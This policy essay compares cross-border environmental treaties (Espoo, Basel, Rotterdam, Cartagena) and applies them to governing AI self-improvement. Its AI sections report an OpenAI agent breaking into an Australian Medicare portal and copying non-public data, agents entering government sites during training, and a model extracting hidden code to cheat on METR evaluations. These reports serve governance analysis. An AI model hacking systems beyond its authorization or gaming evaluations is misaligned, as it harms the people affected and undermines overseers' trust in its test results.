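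The duties continue after the decision. If, before work starts, either state learns something that could have changed the outcome, it must tell the other immediately, and the other can demand consultations on whether to revise the decision. Either state can also ask for monitoring after the project goes ahead, but the two must agree on whether to do it and how much. If either state finds reasonable grounds to conclude that the refinery is causing significant harm across the border, it must inform the other, and the two must consult on how to reduce the harm.

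Secrecy can weaken each of these steps. The convention does not affect national laws that protect industrial secrets and national security. Unlike the International Law Commission's articles, it doesn't require a host state that relies on secrecy to share as much information as it can.

A host state that skips a step faces mild consequences. An exposed state can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if both states have accepted that route. Otherwise, the main recourse is the Implementation Committee, whose members come from countries in the convention. The committee examines complaints and drafts findings, and the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all members, decides whether to endorse them. The convention describes this review as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented", and it has no provision for fines or for halting a project. A state can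 leave the convention after four years, but its duties continue for any project it has already given notice of.

### When the host state sends no notice

If the host state doesn't send the notice that starts the procedure, an exposed state that believes a listed activity will harm it can demand enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If the two states still disagree, either can take the question to an inquiry commission.

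The commission has three members. Each state appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president who has no ties to either country. A host state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint anyone, because the head of UNECE can fill the empty places. Refusing could still cause delay, since filling all three places would take about six months if every deadline ran to the end. The commission then has two months to give its opinion, or four at most. It decides by majority vote, based on accepted scientific principles, and the two states normally share the cost equally. The opinion is advisory and addresses only whether significant harm is likely, not whether the project should go ahead.

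States first used this procedure over the Bystroe Canal, in the delta where the Danube meets the Black Sea. Ukraine began work on the canal in 2004 to open a deep-water shipping route under its own control and cut the cost of transit. About 80% of the delta's ecosystem lies in Romania, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Ukraine did not notify Romania. It argued that the convention did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory, according to another embassy cable on Scoop. This argument was weak because the convention exists to deal with effects beyond the host state's territory, and a host state nearly always builds within its own borders.

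Romania complained in 2004, and in July 2006 the commission of one Ukrainian, one Romanian and one independent expert found unanimously that significant harm across the border was likely. Shepherd's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* reports that the commission expected dredging to change water levels and destroy floodplain habitats where fish spawn and birds nest. It also expected more sediment downstream to harm fish. Ukraine's own expert joined this finding against Ukraine, which counts in the procedure's favour. But the finding came about two years after the complaint, and Ukraine went on with the project.

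The parties took up the case in Bucharest in May 2008 and found that Ukraine had broken the convention. According to Mediafax's *Espoo Convention* (2008), they urged Ukraine to revoke its final decision on the canal and not to start the second phase of construction. Ukraine promised to reconsider. EPL, a Ukrainian environmental law group, later reported that Ukraine had not annulled the decision and that dredging had continued before the assessment and consultations were complete.

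The case had some effect. According to a Council of Europe document (2009), Ukraine's monitoring of the delta included work to carry out the inquiry commission's recommendations, with special attention to the harms the commission had predicted. When Ukraine planned to rebuild the waterway, it held a public discussion of the plan, recorded in the Ukrainian Sea Ports Authority's *Report on the Public Discussion of the planned activity* (2023). Romania's environment ministry has an English translation of that report on its website, so Romania was evidently receiving documents that it had not received in 2004. Romania gained information and some attention to its concerns, but it did not stop the dredging.

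### Hinkley Point C and the meaning of "likely"

Nobody denied that dredging would change the Danube, but the dispute over Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor nuclear power station in south-west England, concerned an event that would probably never happen. The United Kingdom gave planning consent on 19 March 2013 without notifying other countries under the convention. It was confident that the plant would have no significant adverse effect on any other country's environment. That may well be true in normal operation, but a severe accident could send radioactive material a long way. The Irish coast is 150 miles away, according to Energy Voice. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, concluded in *Hinkley Point C* that a severe accident could affect even Central Europe and might require the Austrian authorities to intervene.

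The convention requires notice where significant harm is "likely", which can be read in two ways. If the word refers to the chance that harm will occur at all, a well-designed reactor will almost never meet the test. But most reactors within reach of a border will meet it if the word refers to what would probably follow from an accident. The first reading is closer to ordinary English, but it makes it hard to explain why nuclear reactors are on the list, since the main danger they pose to other countries is an accident. Unlike the International Law Commission's articles, the Espoo text has no definition of risk to settle the matter.

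The Implementation Committee took the broader view. It first told the British government that there was a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", however unlikely an accident might be, Energy Voice reported. Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016) reports that in 2016, after a complaint from the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment, the committee found that the United Kingdom had breached its obligation to discuss the impact of a nuclear accident with the public in other countries. The committee later recommended that the government consider refraining from further work on the site, according to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*.

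These findings went to the Meeting of the Parties in Minsk in June 2017, but the parties did not endorse them. Days later, on 19 June (Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, 2017), the committee of the Aarhus Convention adopted its own findings on Hinkley. That treaty gives the public rights to information and participation in environmental decisions. The committee held that authorities must consider how bad a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. The committee thus rejected the reasoning that a remote accident can be ignored, though its finding does not settle what "likely" means in the Espoo Convention.

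In a letter to Germany on 28 July 2017, *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations*, the British energy ministry (BEIS) maintained that it had not breached the convention. But it offered Germany up-to-date environmental information and 12 weeks to comment, and promised to publish a response to any substantial issues. It also promised to tell Germany of any application for a material change to the plant's consent, even if it expected no significant effect abroad. The offer came more than four years after the original consent, and the government did not stop construction.

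Britain at first took much the same approach to its next large reactor project, Sizewell C on the east coast. According to the Planning Inspectorate, officials who screened the plan for effects abroad identified only the Netherlands for notification, and they identified no countries in two later screenings. Austria took part in the Espoo procedure anyway and received written answers to its questions in April 2022. The Umweltbundesamt found the quantity of documents enormous, but they lacked the severe-accident calculations that Austria needed to judge its own risk. A host state can thus follow the procedure and still withhold the most important information, or never produce it.

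### Ostrovets

Belarus notified Lithuania about its nuclear power station at Ostrovets (also spelled Astravets or Astravyets), about 40 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius, but the two countries disagreed over whether Belarus's assessment and consultation were good enough. In a note published as the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018), Lithuania claimed that a severe accident could affect up to a third of its population. It also complained that Belarus had chosen the site before completing the assessment.

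Construction officially began in 2013. In June 2014, the Meeting of the Parties decided that Belarus had breached the convention by the time it started building. The parties asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and to seek an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, as Mitev (2014) reported in *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*. Belarus did not invite an IAEA mission to review the site until 2017. According to Lithuania, Belarus limited the mission's scope to exclude population density, earthquake risk and the suitability of the ground. If so, the review left out much of what Lithuania most wanted to know.

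*Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the 2017 meeting in Minsk, the Belarusian capital, also reached no new decision on Ostrovets. On 7 February 2019, the parties endorsed the committee's findings at a special session in Geneva. Belarus had mentioned alternative sites and its criteria for choosing between them, but had not provided enough information to justify choosing Ostrovets. It had therefore broken the articles on the assessment documents, on consultation about alternatives and on the final decision.

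Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the convention sets no standard for how much information is enough and that the committee had not explained what was missing. It also claimed it had been denied a proper chance to respond. The first complaint has some force, because the convention lists what the documents must cover without specifying how detailed they must be. But consultation about alternatives has little value if the exposed state cannot find out why the host rejected them. By 2019, Belarus had also been building on the chosen site for six years, so better documents would have explained the choice without reopening it.

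The finding did not stop the plant. The parties reaffirmed the breach in December 2020, at a meeting that Lithuania hosted, and the first reactor has been operating since June 2021, according to the IAEA (2022). In December 2023, the parties reaffirmed the breach again and noted insufficient progress on the Espoo Convention Implementation Committee's recommendations, according to *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023), from Lithuania's Ministry of the Environment. By then, Belarus and Lithuania were sending the committee annual reports on the case and commenting on each other's reports.

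Lithuania had already decided to refuse electricity from the plant, and it presented the 2019 finding as legal support for this, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*. Although the convention had no penalty to impose on Belarus, its finding helped Lithuania justify imposing one.

### What the procedure has achieved

States have applied the convention and its protocol on government plans and programmes in more than 1,000 cross-border cases, according to UN Today. The three disputes above are a poor sample of these, because cases reach an inquiry commission or the Implementation Committee when something has gone wrong, such as documents arriving late or answers that don't satisfy the neighbouring country. According to the Finnish guidance, the procedure eases tensions because people across the border learn about a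 project before rumours spread and can give the authorities their views.

It is harder to tell how often the procedure has changed a project. UN Today describes how countries can use it to move roads, reduce noise and protect wildlife corridors, but it names no project that a host state altered for a neighbour's sake. The total of 1,000 cases includes any in which a government gave notice, collected comments and changed nothing. Over so many cases, some designs probably changed, particularly where the exposed state asked for something cheap and the host had not yet settled its plans. The evidence that states share more information is stronger, since even Ukraine and the United Kingdom eventually supplied documents they had not offered at first.

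The procedure has not stopped host states that were determined to go ahead. Ukraine kept dredging, the United Kingdom kept building and Belarus switched on its reactor. In each case, the authoritative finding came after the host state had approved the project or begun work, when changing the plan would have been far more expensive. According to the abstract of *Hazardous installations outside the EU* (2026), a study of the Ostrovets proceedings, those proceedings showed the limits of cross-border assessment in practice.

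Part of the weakness is that governments judge one another at the Meeting of the Parties and may have similar projects of their own. Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups, says the Implementation Committee found in 2014 that Ukraine had breached the convention by extending the life of two old reactors without considering its neighbours, and that the parties refused to endorse the finding. Bankwatch campaigns against such projects, but the outcome of the 2017 meeting in Minsk fits its complaint that the parties accept or reject findings for political reasons.

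Governments can also invoke national security to avoid their obligations. When the Implementation Committee examined a barrier that Poland had built through Białowieża Forest, on its border with Belarus, the EU defended Poland. In June 2026, it declared that the convention's secrecy clause covered border-defence projects of this kind, according to the Council of the European Union. The clause protects laws that keep certain information confidential, but the EU stretched it to cover the project itself, which would let a host state avoid the whole procedure for work it considers vital to its security.

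## An Espoo-style procedure applied to AI self-improvement

Governments wrote the Espoo Convention for projects such as refineries, whose site, capacity and opening date stay fixed while officials study them. AI research lacks such fixed features, but a hypothetical case shows which steps of the procedure would still work.

A developer in the host state has a new, unreleased model that already writes most of the company's code. In January its managers decide that, starting in April, AI systems will propose, run and judge most of the experiments for the next model, while staff set the goals and read a weekly summary. The main training run will start in July, staff will begin using the finished model in September, and customers will get it in December. A small country with no AI company fears that research agents could escape from the developer's computers into its hospitals and ministries,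 and it wants proof that the developer could stop them.

The Espoo Convention as it stands would give the small country no say. AI research is not on its list of activities, and a company generally needs no permit for it, so there is no official decision for anyone abroad to take part in. The host state would first have to create one by requiring a licence for this kind of handover. The rest of the case assumes that it has done so and has promised to notify other countries before granting the licence.

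### What should trigger the notice

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can calculate its figure months before the run, and the host state can check it against the number of chips and how long they will run. But the figure is little help in telling whether people or AI do the research. Any threshold low enough to cover the leading developers would also cover models that people designed with little help from AI. METR's findings on Anthropic suggest that a company can shift research from people to AI without an unusual compute figure. In the example, the July training run would trigger a notice, but the April handover would not, because each experiment uses little compute.

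A capability threshold is closer to the danger. The host state might have to give notice once tests showed that the developer's best model could complete most week-long research tasks alone. The developer can run such tests, and so can outside evaluators if the developer gives them access. The small country could test only public models, which may not include the developer's best. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still claim that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, a claim that the unreleased models contradict.

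Evaluators with better access also struggle. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete therefore depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It cautioned that the test was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

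A threshold based on the pace of progress would be just as easy to dispute. METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 for Anthropic, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If the rule required notice when the pace doubled, a reluctant host state could choose the method that gave 1.4.

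A threshold on the share of research that AI does fits the definition of AI self-improvement best, but it is the hardest to check. If AI systems run 900 of 1,000 experiments and people choose the ten results that shape the model, the AI share is 90% when measured by experiments run and close to zero when measured by who chose the results. A developer near the limit could lower its measured share by having an employee click "approve" on every experiment. Only the developer has the logs needed to detect this, so a regulator would need access to them.

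The host state could avoid some of these problems by using compute to decide which companies must report, and asking those companies what they plan to change. Nobody can measure exactly how much of a company's research is done by AI, but managers know when they have decided to stop approving experiments. The developer in the example is large enough that it must report, and its decision in January would trigger the notice without any dispute over benchmarks.

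### Finding the moment of decision

A dam needs one main permit, and the builders cannot pour concrete without it. The developer's plan has several dates that could serve the same purpose. The public release in December is the worst choice, because staff will have used the new model for three months by then, perhaps to build its successor. The danger to other countries can also start well before release. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models entered Australian government websites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation".

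The start of the training run in July is easier to define, because the developer has to reserve thousands of chips for it. But by then, AI systems will have been running the research since April. The handover in April is the right moment in principle, but it is only a change in working practice, which the developer could make gradually. If AI judges 30% of experiments in January, 35% in February and 40% in March, the developer can claim that no month brought a major change.

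One answer is to license a year's research programme instead of a single model. The International Law Commission's articles require fresh permission for a major change, and the licence could specify in advance what counts as major, such as ending human approval for a whole class of experiments. The regulator would add up all changes since the licence began, so the developer could not avoid this requirement by splitting a major change into small ones.

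Requiring fresh permission for every new internal model would be harder to manage. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If each had needed its own notice and a six-month reply period, the host state would have had to run three overlapping procedures, and other countries would have been commenting on one model while the company trained the next.

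### Whom to notify

When a refinery is planned on a river, officials can use a map to identify which countries to notify. But an AI agent can reach any computer on an open network, so a developer's plan for AI self-improvement exposes every country to risk.

The host state could write to every other government at once. This would be quick and would avoid arguments about which states are affected. But a letter to more than 190 governments will soon reach journalists and competitors, so the host state would include only what it was willing to publish. If 40 countries each replied with ten questions, officials would also have 400 to answer, many of them the same question in different words.

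A UN body could receive the notice, circulate it and combine other countries' questions. Under a convention adopted after Chernobyl, a state can warn the countries at risk from a nuclear accident either directly or through the IAEA. The IAEA also has inspectors and long experience of handling governments' secrets. No UN body has comparable experience with AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes assessments rather than handling confidential notices. A new office would need staff who understand the research to do much more than pass messages between governments.

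Regional representatives could see more than national ones because there would be fewer of them. If each of the UN's five regional groups sent two experts, ten people could read a file that the host state would never send to 190 capitals. But a country may not trust its region's experts to press its concerns. Australia, for example, belongs to the Western European and Others Group, which includes many US allies and has the United States as an observer. An Australian minister might reasonably doubt that a shared representative would press Washington hard.

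The host state could combine these routes. Every country would get a short public notice through the UN office, and the regional experts would read the full file and ask questions on behalf of their members. If an AI agent had already broken into a particular country's systems, the host state would warn that country directly.

### What the notice can contain

Much of what the small country needs to know is not secret. The notice can give the date of the handover and list the decisions people will still make. It can also describe the kinds of harm the developer considered, how likely the developer thought each was, and what it would do if an agent escaped. A list of earlier incidents is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents took actions that users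 had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Including such a list in the notice may embarrass a company, but it gives competitors little help, provided details of unrepaired flaws go only to the people who have to repair them.

The developer has good reason to withhold its training methods, its code and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that anyone could use to run a copy. In the notice, the developer can disclose that it monitors its agents, identify who tested this safeguard and report how often it failed. It should leave out exactly what sets off an alarm, because an attacker could use that information to avoid detection.

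The evidence behind the risk assessment is the hardest part to share. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. An exposed state that received only the conclusions would, like METR's readers, know that someone had judged the risk to be low but not whether the judgment was sound.

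Confidential review offers a way around this, and METR's work shows that it is practical. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had a private version of the report and other internal data, but could still tell outsiders that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An exposed state needs much the same service from someone who has read both the full file and the notice.

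METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, though, and answered to no foreign government. Under an Espoo-style procedure, the exposed states would choose the experts and the host state would vet them for security. To stop the host from rejecting every candidate it found inconvenient, the rules could let the exposed states name five people and require the host to accept two. These experts would report on questions set in advance, such as whether the shutdown test had covered copies running outside the company's network. The developer could ask them to remove a trade secret, but not to change a conclusion. Companies have had more control than that over some published evaluations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on the final text.

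Cleared experts would not help every country. The United States and China are each unlikely to admit the other's government experts to their leading AI companies. Both would have to rely on experts from third countries, even though each is exposed to whatever the other does.

### What a six-month wait would mean

The International Law Commission's articles give exposed states up to six months to reply. METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes human testers. That length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, six months is one and a half doublings, or about a 2.8-fold increase. If the developer's best model could complete 16-hour tasks when the notice went out, a model at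 the end of the reply period could complete tasks of about 45 hours.

The result depends on both the wait and the doubling time. The last row below shows roughly how long an Espoo inquiry commission could take if every step took as long as its deadline allows.

| Length of wait | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.0-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
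| 45 days | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |

In May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so this example's whole rise from 16 to 45 hours would fall in that range. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure, and their evidence comes from public models.

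Progress has also been uneven. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. A 2.8-fold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean that models are 2.8 times as able to run a research programme, let alone 2.8 times as dangerous.

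Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, which is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a six-month-old notice would be less out of date than the table suggests. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the doubling, so his argument does not show that every developer is moving slowly.

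Even if four months is correct, the effect of a long wait depends on what the developer is allowed to do in the meantime. If the host state must withhold the licence until the replies arrive, the April handover can't start before July. This keeps the plan from running ahead of the consultation, but the developer loses time to competitors in other countries. At the doubled pace METR estimated, a six-month wait would lose about as much progress as a year at the old rate. If the developer is allowed to continue its ordinary research, it loses less, but by July it might have a stronger model than the one in the notice. Fixing the lost time would require other host states to accept similar waits. An outdated notice is easier to fix, because the developer can be required to send updates.

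### Shorter deadlines and conditions set in advance

The host state could complete a basic procedure in 45 days. Exposed states would have two weeks to send questions, and the developer would have one week to answer. Officials and experts would then consult for two weeks, leaving the host state ten days to decide and write its reasons. If the host state sent a notice in late January, it would reach a decision before April. At the four-month doubling time, task length would grow about 1.3-fold over the 45 days.

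A fast procedure would disadvantage small countries. Under Espoo, a country that replies late loses its place, so a two-week deadline could shut out many of the countries the procedure is meant to protect. A latecomer should therefore be able to join the next round. Forty-five days would also be too short for a review as thorough as METR's, which took 11 weeks. At the same doubling time, task length would have grown about 1.6-fold in those 11 weeks.

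Under standing consultation, the same experts would meet the host state every month, so they would already have security clearance and know the developer's work. Between meetings, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about 19%. Anthropic has promised to let in "embedded" third-party evaluators, who would stay with the company instead of visiting for one assessment. The host state could require such evaluators to brief the exposed states' experts as well. Over time, reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation may become reluctant to criticize it. Replacing some of them each year would help, though newcomers would take time to learn the work.

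The host state could also consult once on conditions and then let the developer work within them. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that contain AI. It can approve a manufacturer's plan for future software changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it keeps to the plan. In the example, the January consultation could cover the handover, the training run and the first internal use together. The licence might deny research agents open internet access and require outside evaluators to test the shutdown procedure every month. If a test failed, people would have to go back to approving experiments until the developer had fixed the problem.

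This would still be consultation, because the host state would set the conditions, even over other countries' objections. The conditions would cover only dangers that someone had foreseen in January. They would work best for things an inspector can see, such as a network connection or the date of a test. A condition that stopped the research once models could complete 100-hour tasks would depend on measurements that METR itself finds difficult.

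The small country might gain something from the procedure, though probably less than it wanted. The host state would almost certainly refuse a request to delay the handover until December. A request for restricted internet access and a phone line staffed at night would have a better chance, since both are easy to arrange and the plan can still be changed in January.

### A late warning in Australia

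Espoo's duty to warn other countries of harm continues after the host state approves a project. The best-documented case of an AI company giving a foreign government late notice comes from Australia. It was a security incident involving an AI agent that was looking for information on medical spending, so it did not concern AI self-improvement.

The agent belonged to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), it failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and copied non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in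 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The company therefore waited about four weeks to disclose it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman during that time, a week before the government received formal word of the break-in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to those affected, but had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

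The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the warning until 19 September, nine days after the email. A duty to notify is of limited use if the message goes to an inbox that staff check once a day. The International Health Regulations address this problem for disease outbreaks by requiring each government to keep an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any time.

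Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the email. He also said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is much faster than 84 days, but it may still be too slow. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The deadline for reporting an incident therefore needs to be set in hours, even if plans can wait for weeks.

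The company gave the warning, whereas an Espoo-style duty would fall on the United States as the host state. The US government has since announced a channel with China for AI incidents, but it does not cover Australia.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that AI developers will have to tell the government quickly about serious incidents, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans. A new regulator will be able to impose large fines. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's more cautious wording, which advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and reports that the government did not release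 the findings behind the recommendations.

Australia had not set a reporting deadline when it announced the plan. HeadTopics reports that companies that disclose incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, and that OpenAI is unlikely to be penalized for the Medicare incident, which broke no existing Australian law. Ministers hoped to pass the legislation in early 2027. It would require developers to report agents that had already misbehaved, but nothing announced so far would require a foreign developer to tell Australia in advance that it planned to hand its research to AI systems.

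## What prior informed consent allows a state to refuse

Notification and consultation leave the decision with the host state, but three environmental treaties let a country refuse hazardous imports. Under their procedure, called prior informed consent, a hazardous item may enter a country only after that country has received information about it and agreed. Small states have this right on the same terms as large ones, so supporters of a veto over AI self-improvement could cite these treaties as evidence that governments already accept a veto. But the right covers only what enters a country's own territory, and much of the danger from AI self-improvement would not arrive as an import.

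### Consent to each shipment of waste

The Basel Convention of 1989 covers hazardous waste that moves between countries. InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* gives the text in force in January 2025.

If a company wants to ship used solvents through one country to an incinerator in another, the exporting country must notify the transit and importing countries in writing, or make the company do so. The notice must explain how the shipment could affect health and the environment, in a language the importing country accepts. The importing country can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information. It must reply in writing, but the convention sets no deadline. The exporting country may not let the solvents leave until it has confirmation of the written consent and of a contract for their safe disposal, so the importing country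 can block the shipment by never replying.

The transit country has 60 days to reply, and the solvents may not leave without its written consent either. If it has waived this requirement in advance, the shipment can go ahead after 60 days without a reply. One consent can cover up to 12 months of regular shipments of the same waste along the same route.

Russia has proposed requiring importing countries to reply within 90 days. The parties disagreed about whether this would solve the procedure's problems and postponed the decision in May 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). A deadline would help exporters, but a ministry with few staff is better protected by a rule that no export can go ahead until it replies.

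A shipment without consent, or with consent obtained by fraud, is illegal traffic. If the exporter is at fault, the exporting country must ensure that the waste is returned within 30 days or, if that is impracticable, disposed of properly. This remedy depends on the waste being a physical load that can be shipped back. A country that discovered an unauthorized AI model on its computers could delete the copies it found, but it could not know it had found them all.

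The exporting country must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe that the importing country will not manage the waste safely, even if that country has agreed to take it. An amendment in force since December 2019 bans exports of hazardous waste from the European Union, Liechtenstein and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. The ban binds only the states that have accepted it, 104 by 2025. Its supporters argued that shipments to developing countries were especially likely to end in unsafe disposal, even when the receiving government had consented. The same worry would apply to a poor country that accepted a risky AI project in return for investment.

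### One decision for each chemical

Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country decides once about importing each chemical, and the decision applies to all later shipments. The procedure covers only chemicals listed in Annex III, which by 2025 had more than 50 entries, mostly pesticides. The Official Journal of the European Union (2003) has the convention's full text.

A chemical usually gets onto the list after countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted it and reported this to the convention's secretariat. A committee of government-appointed experts checks the reports against the convention's criteria. If they meet the criteria, the committee recommends listing the chemical and drafts a guide to its hazards. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states, then decides by consensus whether to list it.

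Once the chemical is on the list and the guide has gone out, each country has nine months to consent to imports, refuse them or set conditions. It can also send an interim reply, for example asking for help in evaluating the chemical. The secretariat circulates the replies every six months, and exporting countries then have six months to make their companies comply. Enforcement therefore begins in the exporting country, which helps importing countries whose customs officers have no laboratory.

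If a country doesn't reply, the secretariat sends a reminder and reports the failure to the other parties. Six months after that report, exporters must stop sending the chemical for a year. They may still send it if the country has registered it, has used or imported it before without banning it, or gives explicit consent. A country that doesn't reply is therefore well protected against a new chemical but has little protection against one its farmers already use.

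A country that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop producing it for its own market. This rule prevents a government from using a safety procedure to protect a local manufacturer. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a country could not reject an American model as too dangerous while allowing a similar Chinese model or building its own.

The convention also limits what parties can treat as confidential. They may not withhold a chemical's hazard classification, the precautions for handling it or the summary results of toxicity tests. An AI treaty could likewise bar parties from withholding the summary results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

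### Modified organisms and scientific doubt

The Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms, meaning plants, animals and microbes with a new combination of genetic material created through modern biotechnology. The protocol is annexed to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements*. Its consent procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first import of an organism for release into the environment, such as a modified seed for planting.

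The exporting country must notify the importing country or make the exporter do so. From receiving the notice, the importing country has 90 days to acknowledge it and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for information don't count toward the limit. Unless it approves without conditions, it must give reasons. Missing either deadline does not count as consent, though the importing country can agree at the outset that the import may proceed after a further wait of at least 90 days.

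An importing country can refuse even when the harm is scientifically uncertain. It must still base its decision on a risk assessment, but it can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. This is a much stronger position than an exposed state has under the no-harm rule, where the International Law Commission expects the exposed state to substantiate its concern.

Two exemptions matter for the comparison with AI. Grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, in which each importing country decides under its own law. Imports for "contained use", such as work in a sealed laboratory, are also exempt from the consent procedure if the laboratory meets the importing country's standards and has measures that effectively limit the organisms' contact with the outside world. An AI developer might describe its internal research as contained use. But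 OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation, so a similar test for AI should depend on what the agents can reach, not on whether customers can use them.

| Treaty | What needs consent | Time to reply | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Each shipment of waste, or regular shipments for up to 12 months | No limit for the importing country, 60 days for a transit country | The shipment may not leave, unless the transit country has waived written consent |
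| Rotterdam | Each chemical on the shared list | 9 months | Exports stop for a year, except for chemicals already in use |
| Cartagena | The first import of an organism for release | 90 days to acknowledge, 270 days to decide | No consent |

China is a party to all three treaties, while the United States has joined none of them.

### The deadlock over chrysotile asbestos

A country's rights under the Rotterdam Convention depend on which chemicals are on the shared list, and any party can keep a chemical off it. Objections have long kept chrysotile, or white asbestos, off the list. The World Health Organization classes it as a carcinogen, but builders in many countries still use it in roofing sheets and cement pipes. In 2006, the parties agreed that it met the criteria for listing. Most wanted to list it, but Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru objected.

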